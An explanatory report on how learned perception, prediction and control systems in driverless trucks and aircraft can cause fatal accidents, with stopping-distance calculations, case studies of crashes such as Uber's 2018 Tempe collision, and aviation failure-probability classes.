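# Fatal errors in AI truck driving and aircraft piloting, and what should be shown before deployment

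## Learned driving and piloting systems and where they are in use

A learned driving or piloting system is software that controls a vehicle at least partly through behaviour learned from data rather than rules written by engineers. On some highways in the southern United States, it now drives loaded tractor-trailers with nobody at the wheel. Aviation is much further behind. Learned software has flown experimental and military aircraft, and regulators are drafting rules for it, but airliners still fly with two pilots. An error in either kind of system can kill people, so its developer has to show that it is safe enough to release, and somebody else has to judge whether it is.

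Fong (2026) reports in *Has the Autonomous Trucking Revolution Arrived?* that trucking causes over five thousand deaths a year, and that autonomous trucking start-ups are adamant their technology will fix the industry's safety problem.

### How an automated truck drives

Most automated trucks split driving into four jobs that the software repeats many times a second: perception, prediction, planning and control. Suppose a truck is on an interstate at night and a broken-down car is stopped in its lane.

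Perception turns raw sensor readings into a list of what is around the truck. Most developers, according to Fong, combine cameras, radar and lidar, which measures the surroundings with laser pulses. A neural network (a program with millions of numbers that are adjusted during training) picks out and labels objects in these readings, and other code tracks them from one moment to the next. The entry for a stopped car gives its distance in metres, its lane and a speed of zero. Transport Topics' *Aurora Debuts First Driverless Trucking Service in US* reports that the sensors of Aurora, a Pittsburgh developer, can detect objects more than 400 yards away. A truck travelling at 65 miles an hour covers 400 yards in between 12 and 13 seconds, so the rest of the system has that long to respond to a stationary object detected at that distance.

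Prediction estimates where each object on the list will be over the next several seconds. This is easy for a standing car if perception measured its speed correctly, but harder for the car in the next lane, which may pull across. The planner then generates possible paths with speeds attached, rejects those that would cause a collision or break a traffic rule, and scores the rest. Here the candidates are to brake in lane or move left into a gap. Control converts the chosen path into a steering angle, brake pressure and engine torque, then measures how far the truck has strayed from the path and corrects for it. Nearly all systems use learning for perception, but many use none for control.

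An end-to-end system replaces some or all of these modules with one model that engineers train as a whole to turn sensor readings into a planned path. Such a model can use information that would be lost if engineers had to decide in advance which objects and details to pass to the planner, such as a load that has started to wobble. But a single network may not produce an intermediate result that engineers can test. With separate modules, they can check whether perception found a stopped car without testing the braking.

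Some developers try to build learned driving systems that can also be checked. *Rationale Behind Human-Led Autonomous Truck Platooning* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the system from Waabi, a Canadian company, as built around models that are end-to-end but interpretable. Aurora uses a framework it calls Verifiable AI to try to keep its trucks within traffic law. An outsider cannot learn much from either label about how well the system can be checked.

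### Why a classic autopilot is not a learned system

Automation is far older in aircraft than in trucks, and almost none of it is learned. An autopilot that holds altitude compares the altitude the pilot selected with the altitude the instruments measure. Call the difference *e*. The autopilot then moves the elevator, the hinged surface on the tail that pitches the nose up or down, by something like

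$$K_P\,e + K_I\int e\,dt + K_D\,\frac{de}{dt}$$

The first term corrects the present error, the second corrects an error that persists, and the third damps the correction so that the aircraft does not overshoot. Engineers chose the three constants and can explain why. Real autopilots nest several such loops and vary the constants with airspeed, also by written rules. Autopilots of this sort have landed airliners since the 1960s without any learned components.

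A reviewer can trace each line of conventional flight software back to a written requirement, but no one writes requirements for the individual numbers inside a neural network. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026), which certifies aircraft in the EU, warns that requirements may not describe learned behaviour as fully as they describe conventional systems, and that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process behind it.

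### Five terms

A *learned component* is a part of the software whose behaviour comes from training, such as the network that detects the stopped car in camera images. The altitude formula above is not a learned component.

The *operating domain* is the set of roads, routes, weather, speeds or flight conditions in which the developer intends a system to work. When Aurora launched its service in 2025, its domain was the highway between Dallas and Houston. Developers extend domains in stages. According to Aurora's *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026), its software already handled seven miles of streets to and from the highway in Houston, while the company had only just begun supervised tests involving weigh stations and refuelling at truck stops.

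A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to an accident. A truck approaching a broken-down car that it has not detected is a hazard, even if the car is moved in time.

*Fallback* is what the system does when it cannot continue normally, such as pulling onto the shoulder and stopping. US rules require a driver who stops there to set out warning triangles, but a driverless truck has nobody aboard to do it. In 2026 the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates trucking companies, agreed to let driverless trucks use beacons on the cab instead. Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production* reports that the agency did so despite heavy opposition from the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association and truck safety groups.

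A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated operating domain. Aurora completed one before it removed the human operators from its cabs. A safety case for daytime driving on one highway does not cover night driving on another. *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that the company has since used the same framework to validate night driving and new routes to El Paso, Phoenix and Laredo.

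### Levels of automation

For road vehicles the usual scale comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body formerly called the Society of Automotive Engineers.

| SAE level | What the automation does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or brakes briefly in an emergency | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and watches the road |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road throughout, ready to act at once |
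| 3 | Drives within its operating domain | May look away, but must take over on request |
| 4 | Drives within its operating domain and carries out its own fallback | Nothing, within that domain |
| 5 | Drives wherever a human could | Nothing |

All the driverless truck companies are aiming for Level 4, the first level at which the machine, not a human, is responsible for the fallback. Fong describes Level 4 as driving with no human driver present and with remote assistance on call. That is how the companies use it, but a Level 4 truck can have someone in it as long as it doesn't depend on that person to take the wheel. Level 3 would be easier to build, but Fong says the industry would very much like to avoid settling for it because a driver has to stay in the cab.

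EASA's scale grades the relation between an AI system and the person using it. Level 0 AI gathers and analyses information without direct contact with the user or any link to a decision. Level 1 AI assists a person, for instance by pointing out another aircraft to a pilot. Level 2 AI takes decisions or actions itself while a human oversees it, and Level 3 AI operates with limited or no human intervention in real time. These levels do not match the driving levels with the same numbers, since a Level 3 truck has a driver on call, whereas a Level 3 aircraft system may have nobody intervening. EASA's scale covers only AI, so it excludes a classic autopilot, however much of the flying it does.

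### Trucks in December 2026

Aurora has gone furthest on public highways. It began hauling freight without a driver between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025, after a four-year pilot that covered 3 million miles, only about 1,200 of them with no human driving. By July 2026 it had 10 driverless routes across the southern US. Its driverless mileage passed 250,000 in January 2026, according to Aurora's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026), and reached nearly 440,000 by the end of June.

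"Driverless" here means that nobody is driving, though someone may be aboard. Shortly after the 2025 launch, the truck maker Paccar asked Aurora to put an observer in the driver's seat. Aurora said that there was no safety problem and that the observer did not interact with the truck while it drove itself. Observers rode on Aurora's driverless fleet until the company introduced its second-generation trucks in July 2026, according to FreightWaves' *Aurora races toward scale with new driverless hardware*, so most of the 440,000 miles were driven with a person in the cab. If Aurora's account is right, those miles are still evidence of how the software drives, but they are weaker evidence of how an empty truck would handle a breakdown, since helping with breakdowns was part of the observer's job. Even on the new trucks, a member of the roadside assistance team may ride in the rear seat on some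 trips. FreightWaves also reported that, at the time of the July launch, neither Paccar nor Volvo had fully approved running without an observer.

The fleet is also small. According to Land Line, in late October Aurora had a little over 20 new trucks built and about to join the fleet, and expected to have 200 in operation by the end of the year. Aurora planned to reach a rate of 20 trucks a week in early December. Four weeks at that rate would add 80 trucks, so the 200 is best read as a target.

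Kodiak AI, a Californian company, first ran driverless trucks in an easier setting than the highway. They haul sand for fracking in the Permian Basin, an oil-producing region of Texas and New Mexico, for the firm Atlas Energy Solutions. Its highway runs between Dallas and Houston still carried a "safety observer" in September, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026), though the company said that its trucks were completing the trip without the observer taking control. Because the observer can take control, this person is effectively a safety driver. Kodiak plans to remove the observer by the end of 2026, and in September Kodiak AI (2026) put the readiness of its safety case at 93%. That figure measures the company's progress through its own preparations, not how likely the trucks are to be safe.

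Other developers are less far along. Waabi now hauls cement from Dallas to a data-centre site in West Texas on highways and city streets, but it does not expect to run without a driver until 2027, according to *Автономные грузовики Waabi уже выполняют перевозки цемента из Далласа на стройку дата-центра* (2026), a Russian-language news report. Waabi has not disclosed how many trucks are involved or whether a safety driver rides in them. PlusAI carries paid freight in Texas with a safety driver and has agreed to license its software to T2, a Japanese trucking company, according to the two firms' announcement in Business News This Week, *PlusAI and T2 Partner on Autonomous Trucks in Japan*. Bot Auto, a smaller Houston developer, completed a test run with an empty cab in 2025. In China, driverless heavy trucks operate mostly in mines and ports, away from public traffic. On highways, Chinese developers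 such as Pony.ai have pursued convoys in which a human drives the first truck. Lu and colleagues favour that arrangement for North America too, arguing that a professional in the lead truck can exercise judgment in situations the software was not prepared for.

Texas is the centre of autonomous trucking, though California has begun to permit tests of heavy autonomous trucks despite a lawsuit by the Teamsters union (Lockridge, 2026, *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*). Lu and colleagues list three early developers, Starsky Robotics, Embark and TuSimple, among those that ceased operations between 2018 and 2024.

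### Aircraft in December 2026

No learned system flies airline passengers. US rules require at least two pilots on an airline flight, and European rules require the same for large airliners. Some manufacturers want to loosen this requirement, which pilots' unions defend.

Learned software has controlled aircraft mostly in trials. In 2020 Airbus finished a project in which an A350 took off and landed automatically with the help of image recognition, whereas existing systems depend on radio signals from the ground. In 2023 the US military research agency DARPA and the Air Force had machine-learned programs fly a modified F-16 against a crewed one in mock combat, with safety pilots aboard the modified aircraft. Products closer to market do less. Avidyne, an American avionics maker, and the Swiss company Daedalean developed a system, Level 1 on EASA's scale, that uses cameras and a neural network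 to detect other aircraft and show them to the pilot. They sought US certification for it.

EASA expects near-term uses of AI in aviation to be "incremental rather than dramatic". It lists assistance to pilots and air traffic controllers, drone operations, predictive maintenance and the analysis of safety data. Much of its rulebook for AI is still in draft. It published proposed specifications in November 2025 and a proposed third issue of its guidance in June 2026. The second issue, from 2024, covers Levels 1 and 2.

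### Stopping, and having to fly on

A truck's fallback can usually be short. Its brakes, steering and computers must keep working long enough to bring it to the shoulder, which is why Aurora and Waabi both build in backups for all three. Stopping has its own dangers, as the dispute over warning triangles suggests, and a truck that stops in a live lane at night may well cause a crash. But once the truck has stopped somewhere safe, no split-second decisions remain, and a person can drive out to it.

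An aircraft cannot stop in flight if the system flying it fails. Its wings hold it up only while it moves fast enough through the air, so whatever takes over must keep flying, find a runway and land. Over an ocean this can take hours, since regulators allow some twin-engine airliners to fly routes with points more than three hours from the nearest suitable airport on one engine. At present, the pilots are the backup. If a learned traffic detector fails, they look out of the window, and if the autopilot disconnects, one of them flies by hand. Without pilots aboard, a backup system would have to watch for traffic, fly the aircraft, find a runway and land, in whatever weather it met.

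## How an error in a driverless truck can kill

A software error can hurt people only if it moves a truck or fails to slow one. Tracing a fatal accident means identifying first the part that went wrong, then the hazard that followed, how much time remained, and why nothing else on the vehicle used that time to prevent the accident. Time matters because most perception errors are brief. A wrong label may disappear with the next set of sensor readings, but it becomes dangerous if it lasts so long that the truck can no longer stop in time. That limit depends on the truck's stopping distance.

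### The stopping distance

A truck at 65 mph covers 29 metres a second. If its system takes *t* seconds to respond and its brakes then slow it at *a* metres per second squared, a truck travelling at speed *v* stops in

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A truck travelling at 29 m/s (about 65 mph) needs about 104 metres to stop if its brakes take hold after half a second and then slow it at 4.7 m/s², roughly what the US brake standard requires of most loaded tractors. It covers 14.5 metres during the delay and another 90 while braking. On a slippery road, where it might slow at only 2.5 m/s², it needs about 183 metres. If the software spends three seconds treating a stopped car as something harmless, the truck travels another 87 metres before it begins to respond.

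Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) gives 65 mph as the truck's cruising speed and 75 mph as its limit when merging or overtaking.

| Speed and time lost | Dry road | Slippery road |
|---|---|---|
| 65 mph, obstacle recognised at once | 104 m | 183 m |
| 65 mph, three seconds lost | 192 m | 271 m |
| 75 mph, obstacle recognised at once | 136 m | 242 m |
| 75 mph, three seconds lost | 237 m | 342 m |

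Braking removes the same amount of energy with every metre, but energy depends on the square of speed, so a truck loses much of its speed in the last few metres before it stops. A truck that starts braking one second too late on the dry road therefore hits the obstacle at about 37 mph, and one that starts three seconds too late hits it at 64 mph. A loaded truck can weigh 80,000 pounds, and either impact could kill the people in a stopped car.

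Recent sensors reach well beyond these distances. Uber's test cars in 2018 carried a lidar with a range of just over 100 metres and radar that reached 180, according to the *Vehicle Automation Report* by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). With that lidar alone, a truck at 65 mph could barely have stopped in time on a dry road and could not have done so on a slippery one. Aurora says its long-range lidar reaches more than 450 metres, which at that speed leaves about 12 seconds to spare on the dry road and 9 on the slippery one. Heavy Duty Trucking reports that the next generation detects objects at 1,000 metres.

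But these are distances at which a sensor can detect an object, and recognising it may take longer. A bend, a hill or the trailer in front can also hide a stopped car until the truck is much closer. Some objects are harder to see than cars. Aurora uses test tracks to collect data on people lying in the road, because its trucks rarely come across them in traffic.

### Objects missed or misclassified

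The best-documented example involved a car. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was roughly 110 metres away. The car was travelling at about 45 mph and could have stopped in a little over 40 metres within its own braking limits, so the system could have waited more than three seconds to brake and still stopped in time. The NTSB reconstructed what the system did in those seconds.

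| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown | Switching between still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the SUV's lane |
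| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

The classifier, which was almost certainly learned, never labelled the woman a pedestrian, but that error alone need not have killed her. She was walking steadily towards the SUV's lane, but whenever her label changed, the software stopped using her tracking history to predict her path and treated her as a new object with no known motion. It expected vehicles and bicycles to follow their lanes, treated unknown objects as stationary, and made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Because its engineers had designed it this way, an ordinary inconsistency in a learned component became fatal.

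The braking rules made things worse. Uber's engineers feared that false alarms would cause violent stops, so they programmed a one-second pause, called action suppression, after the system detected an emergency. The pause began 1.2 seconds before impact. When it ended, the SUV could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limits. In that situation, it was designed to sound a warning and slow gradually, not to brake hard just to reduce the force of the impact, and it hit her at 39 mph.

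Uber's system switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the car was driving itself, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. The NTSB found that this removed a layer of safety. It also found that the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone, would probably have had time to avoid the crash or lessen the impact if she had been watching the road.

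Uber later removed the pause and changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changed. In Uber's own simulation, the revised software classified the pedestrian correctly at 88 metres and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. The revised software also included other changes, so the simulation does not show how much either fix contributed.

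A truck at 65 mph that lost the same 4.4 seconds between detection and alarm would be 35 metres from her when the alarm sounded, about a third of the distance it needs to stop on a dry road. Aurora's lidar addresses part of this problem by measuring an object's relative velocity directly, without waiting for a tracking history. But it measures only motion towards or away from the sensor, so it should help a great deal with a stopped car and much less with somebody walking across the lane.

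Sometimes the perception system fails to detect an object at all. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a tractor-trailer that was turning across its path in Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Autopilot had failed to detect the trailer's white side against a bright sky, according to FreightWaves' *Why Robotaxis Keep Failing*. In 2024 two Ford SUVs running the company's hands-free BlueCruise system hit stationary vehicles on highways in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people. *NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* (Skores, 2026) reports that neither the drivers nor the automation braked or steered away. Ford noted that the NTSB had found no equipment failures or quality defects in BlueCruise, which suggests that a system can miss a stopped car even when nothing is broken.

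All three cars had Level 2 systems, which rely on the driver to keep watching, and none had lidar, so they are poor evidence of how often a driverless truck would miss a stopped car. But developers of more automated vehicles have not solved the problem. In May 2026 federal regulators began investigating Avride, whose self-driving cars in Texas had allegedly hit other cars and stationary objects, according to *Regulators Probe Avride Crashes Over Self-Driving Concerns* (Capriel, 2026).

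### Wrong predictions and the wrong manoeuvre

A driverless truck can correctly locate everything around it and still crash because somebody does something the software did not predict. Suppose a car travelling at 65 mph pulls in 30 metres ahead of a truck at the same speed and immediately brakes at 7 m/s². The car stops in about 60 metres, which leaves the truck 90 metres to stop. It needs 104, so it hits the car at about 26 mph. To avoid this, the software has to predict the cut-in or start opening a gap as soon as the car begins to pull in.

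When a person is hidden until the last moment, a driving system has no observed motion from which to predict their path. In January 2026 a Waymo robotaxi struck a nine-year-old crossing a street in a school zone in Santa Monica, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The child had got out of a car in a queue and run between it and the car ahead. Waymo said that its vehicle braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact and estimated that an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph, according to School Transportation News' *Investigation into Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continues Following Latest Collision with Student*. The child reported only minor injuries, and the low starting speed surely helped. The NTSB's preliminary findings do not identify a failed component, learned or otherwise.

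On a highway, the hidden person is more likely to be someone stepping out from behind a broken-down vehicle, and the truck may be doing 65 mph. The best protection is for the truck to move over early. Driverless trucks can do this. Financial Express' *Driverless 18-wheelers are hitting US roads. Are they ready for every emergency?* describes one that changed lanes to give a truck on the shoulder more room.

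Swerving carries its own danger, because a truck has a high centre of gravity and a path that avoids every obstacle may still roll it over. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planning for Distributed Electric-drive Trucks*, simulated this with a load transfer ratio, which compares the vertical load on the left wheels with the load on the right:

$$\text{LTR} = \left|\frac{F_{\text{left}} - F_{\text{right}}}{F_{\text{left}} + F_{\text{right}}}\right|$$

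The ratio is 0 when both sides carry the same load and 1 when one side carries the whole load. The simulation counts a rollover once the ratio passes a set threshold.

When a controller followed collision-free paths, a simulated car scored 96 for its driving and a simulated truck scored 78. Adding rollover prevention to the truck's controller raised its non-rollover score from 84 to 92 but lowered its driving score to 74, because the truck followed the paths less closely. Miao and colleagues conclude that the planner has to account for rollover when it chooses the path. Their truck had three axles with separately driven and steered wheels, so the scores do not apply to an ordinary tractor-trailer. However, following a path closely can also conflict with preventing rollover in a tractor-trailer, and a developer who adapts a planner from cars needs to address that conflict.

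### Leaving the operating domain without noticing

Software can easily enforce some limits of an operating domain. Uber's software would engage only on roads the company had mapped. But the human operator had to judge whether the weather was suitable, and a truck with nobody at the wheel needs another way to do that.

A driverless truck can crash on ice even if its perception and prediction are perfect. If its software assumes a dry road, it may wait to brake until the last moment that would be safe on one, 104 metres from a stopped car. If the road is slippery and the brakes slow the truck at only 2.5 m/s², it hits the car at about 44 mph. Aurora's trucks are not designed for icy roads, and according to its safety report, the company does not send them out in those conditions. At launch, it also limited driverless operation to sustained winds of up to 25 mph and gusts of up to 35 mph. These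 rules are only as reliable as the forecast or the truck's own measurements, since a bridge can freeze before the road on either side of it.

A developer may also fail to realise that its system's operating domain includes something the system cannot handle. Aurora gives the hypothetical example of a developer who never considered that trucks carry oversized loads such as windmill blades. Aurora says its own system has encountered such loads and can respond to them. A real example is the Tempe crash, in which Uber's car was within its defined operating domain but met a situation its designers had not prepared it for. The domain included city roads at night, where people do cross away from crosswalks, and the median near the crash site had brick paving that looked like a footpath.

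### Degraded sensors

Dirt, spray and fog shorten the distance at which a truck can detect things, often gradually. Aurora's system monitors the range and quality of its sensors' signals and cleans the lenses with air and washer fluid. If cleaning is not enough, the truck slows down or pulls over.

By the stopping formula, a truck that can reliably detect a stopped car only 100 metres away must drive no faster than about 63 mph on a dry road and 47 mph on a slippery one. Rain tends to both shorten sensor range and lengthen braking distance, so a truck that corrects for only one of them will still drive too fast. If the truck's monitoring detects a blocked camera, the truck slows down. The dangerous failure is a blocked camera that the monitoring misses because the picture looks clear, even though the stopped car is missing from it. This leads back to the first path, an undetected object.

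Having three kinds of sensor helps, particularly because radar works better in rain and fog than cameras and lidar do. It helps less if the software needs the camera or lidar to tell a stopped car from a road sign.

### Old commands and old maps

A self-driving truck can make a dangerous error that has nothing to do with machine learning. On 6 April 2022, a truck running TuSimple's software veered left across Interstate 10 in Tucson and hit a concrete barrier. A safety driver and an engineer were aboard, and nobody was hurt. The Wall Street Journal's *Self-Driving Truck Accident Draws Attention to Safety at TuSimple* (2022) describes an internal company account in which the truck carried out a left-turn command that was two and a half minutes old. At 65 mph, a truck travels 2.7 miles in that time.

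TuSimple blamed human error. It told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) that the crew had tried to engage the system before the computer had been initialised, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Looks into TuSimple Accident* (2022). Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University told the Journal that this explanation was misleading. They said that a driver should not be able to engage a system that isn't working, and that the truck should reject commands even a couple of hundredths of a second old and never be able to turn so sharply at 65 mph.

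The researchers have the stronger argument. People will sometimes press a button at the wrong moment, and any one of those three checks, all of them conventional software, would probably have kept the mistake from causing a swerve. TuSimple then changed the system so that a person could not engage it until the computer was fully working. TuSimple (2023) announced that the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration had closed its investigation without penalties and that NHTSA had not opened one.

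Maps also go out of date. If a road crew has closed or shifted a lane since the last survey, a truck that relies on its map more than its sensors may steer into the work zone. When one of Aurora's vehicles meets a closed lane, the company can update its map and send the change to every other vehicle. This removes the hazard for the trucks behind only if the first truck detected the closure and the correction is right.

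### Fallbacks that cause harm

In October 2023 a human-driven car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then started to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph, according to FreightWaves. She survived with serious injuries. According to Cruise's recall filing, the software had mistaken the impact for a side collision, after which the vehicle was supposed to clear the lane. The software failed to recognise that a person was under the car, probably at least partly because of errors in learned components, and Cruise had also designed the vehicle to move off after a collision without establishing where the person had gone.

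A human driver who had just hit someone would normally stop and get out to look. A driverless truck has no driver to do this, and a tractor-trailer has far more space beneath it than a small car in which a person could be trapped. After hitting a person, the truck's safest response is probably to stop and stay where it is, even in a lane with moving traffic, until somebody has checked underneath.

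In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man crossing the road and pushed him into a Waymo travelling the other way, according to FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo*. The man later died. The Waymo stopped, and no report so far suggests that its fallback failed.

Asking a human for help is also a fallback, and it can go wrong. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that on 12 January 2026 a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote assistant a message asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed it, and no crash occurred. The assistant made the immediate error, but the design let one wrong answer override the software's correct decision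 to stop.

Koopman argues in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that such incidents merit an investigation even though nobody has died. He is right, because the same sequence would have been fatal if a child had stepped out from the bus.

A driverless vehicle that stops can also block emergency crews. The Dallas Observer (2026) reports that video from around the time of a mass shooting in Austin on 1 March 2026 shows a Waymo in the way of an ambulance near the scene. The video does not show which part of the system failed or whether the delay harmed anyone.

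When a driverless truck stops, the main danger is that another vehicle will hit it. Transport Topics' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* (2026) reports that Aurora's trucks are meant to reach an exit or the shoulder, and that the company sends staff to deal with problems such as a blown tyre. But some stretches of road have no usable shoulder, and a truck that loses power may not reach one. All three people killed in the 2024 BlueCruise crashes were drivers of stationary vehicles. When a car hits a stationary trailer, though, those inside the car are in greater danger, because the car can slide underneath.

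A car driver at 70 mph who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 117 metres to stop. That is farther than many low-beam headlights usefully reach, so the driver depends on the truck's lights, reflective markings and any warning beacons to see a stopped truck in time. More sensitive fault detection reduces the miles trucks drive with a fault, but it also leaves more of them stopped beside, or in, fast traffic.

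### One fault in every truck

Driverless trucks from the same developer run largely the same software, so they share its faults, whereas a human driver's dangerous habit affects only one truck. When a single cause makes many vehicles, or several supposedly independent safeguards, fail at once, engineers call it a common-cause failure.

Suppose a fault causes a dangerous error once in every million miles, and each truck drives 500 miles a day. A fleet of 20 trucks would have such an error about once every 100 days. With 200 trucks, Aurora's target for the end of 2026, the error would occur about every ten days. With the 30,000 trucks that the company hopes to have on the road by 2030, it would occur about 15 times a day. The error rate per mile would stay the same, but engineers would have much less time to correct the fault before the next error.

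One fix can correct a fault in every vehicle that shares it, if the fix works. FreightWaves counted 19 school-bus violations by Waymo vehicles in Austin, including five after the company had updated its software. The January incident came after those. Until a developer understands the fault, its safest option is to stop every vehicle that has it. Uber halted road testing everywhere the day after the Tempe crash, and TuSimple grounded its fleet after the swerve.

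An outside event can also cause many driverless vehicles to fail at once. When a power cut hit San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymos blocked streets and the company had to suspend service, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. Waymo later said that its cars could treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation, and that these requests had piled up. Each car's fallback was reasonable on its own, but many cars needed the same staff at the same time, so the bottleneck was in the support arrangements rather than in a learned component.

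Teamsters California, which represents truck drivers, cites the blackout as a reason for caution about heavy driverless trucks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California regulators rushed their decision on driverless trucks, Teamsters' lawsuit says*. Highway trucks meet few traffic lights, but a sudden storm or a network outage along Interstate 45 could make dozens of them try to pull onto the shoulder at the same time.

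### Automated-truck crashes on record

By early December 2026, investigators were not known to have attributed any death to a heavy truck driving itself on a US highway. Aurora alone had passed 500,000 driverless miles by October, too few to draw much of a conclusion about fatal crashes. The known crashes of automated trucks happened with people aboard, and the better-documented ones, apart from TuSimple's, began with something another driver did.

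*Behind the scenes of Waymo's worst automated truck crash* describes how a truck forced a Waymo test truck off the road in 2022 and drove away. The safety driver suffered injuries that Waymo classed as moderate. The automation was not at fault. More recently, a vehicle sideswiped the trailer of an Aurora truck between Fort Worth and El Paso at over 65 mph. Aurora's *Detecting and responding to a sideswipe* explains that the system detected the vehicle coming and planned to move onto the shoulder, and that the operator aboard took control after the impact. Aurora's account shows no failed component, learned or otherwise. But an alert human driver would probably have used the horn, which the driverless trucks on Texas highways could not do by themselves as of October 2026.

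## How an error in a learned piloting system can kill

Developers have proposed learned components for jobs at every stage of a flight, from taxiing out to landing. In most of these jobs a wrong output could kill someone if nothing else corrects it in time.

| Proposed job | Example of a wrong output | Worst credible outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the runway by camera | A false position, or the wrong runway | The aircraft flies into the ground or lands on top of another |
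| Following a taxiway centreline | A different painted line | The aircraft enters a runway in front of one taking off |
| Avoiding collisions | Advice to turn towards the other aircraft | Mid-air collision |
| Estimating weight | An estimate that is too low | A terrain warning comes too late, or a worn part breaks in flight |
| Advising the crew | A diversion to an airport with unsuitable weather | The aircraft runs out of fuel or crashes on landing |
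| Flying uncrewed cargo aircraft | Any of the above, with no pilot aboard to correct it | Collision with an airliner, or a crash into people on the ground |

Many airports lack the radio equipment that existing automatic landing systems need. Airbus Acubed's *How Wayfinder is Using Neural Networks for Vision-Based Autonomous Landing* explains that an aircraft meant to land itself almost anywhere must work without it. But at airports without this equipment, the aircraft also cannot use it to check its camera system.

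Errors during taxiing can kill, even though taxiing is slow. The deadliest accident in aviation history was a 1977 runway collision between two Boeing 747s in Tenerife, which killed 583 people.

Pilots are probably least likely to catch an error when it is in the collision-avoidance system. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, killing 71 people, after one crew obeyed a controller's order to descend while its collision-avoidance system was telling it to climb. Pilots must now follow the system over the controller and begin responding within about five seconds. This rule saves lives when the system's advice is correct, but it also gives pilots little chance to question a mistaken instruction.

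ACAS X, the planned successor to the collision avoidance system airliners carry today, draws its advice from precomputed tables that fill hundreds of gigabytes. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that a current flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory, so researchers have trained neural networks to reproduce the tables in less space. In tests on simplified tables, their best networks got at least 97% of the entries right. Some of the errors could send an aircraft towards the one it should avoid, so the design also stores the correct answer for every entry the network gets wrong.

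A wrong estimate of a helicopter's weight can do harm more slowly. Helicopters have no weight sensor, so crews add up the fuel, passengers and cargo and use a cautious total. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche et al., 2026) describes a network that estimates weight from 14 flight measurements during take-off. Its average error must be below 3% of the maximum take-off weight, which for a five-tonne helicopter is 150 kg, or about two passengers. The error on some flights could be larger. The estimate would feed terrain warnings and calculations of when to retire mechanical parts. If it were too low for years, a part could carry more load than its records showed.

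An uncrewed cargo aircraft can kill people on the ground or in other aircraft, even though it carries nobody. A loaded Cessna Caravan, a type that developers have chosen for such trials, weighs about four tonnes and may share airspace with airliners.

### Failure classes and their limits

Aviation engineers classify each way a system can fail, called a failure condition, by the harm it could do. For large airliners, US and European guidance sets a maximum average probability per flight hour for each class.

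| Class | Effect | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew or slightly less safety margin | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much less safety margin or much more work, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A large loss of safety margin, a crew near its limits, or a few deaths or serious injuries | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

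*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) gives one occurrence per billion flight hours as the limit for each catastrophic failure condition on a transport aircraft. Regulators derived this limit from the accident record. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft system failures caused roughly a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided that rate equally among them. A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 333 years to fly a billion hours. Also, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is.

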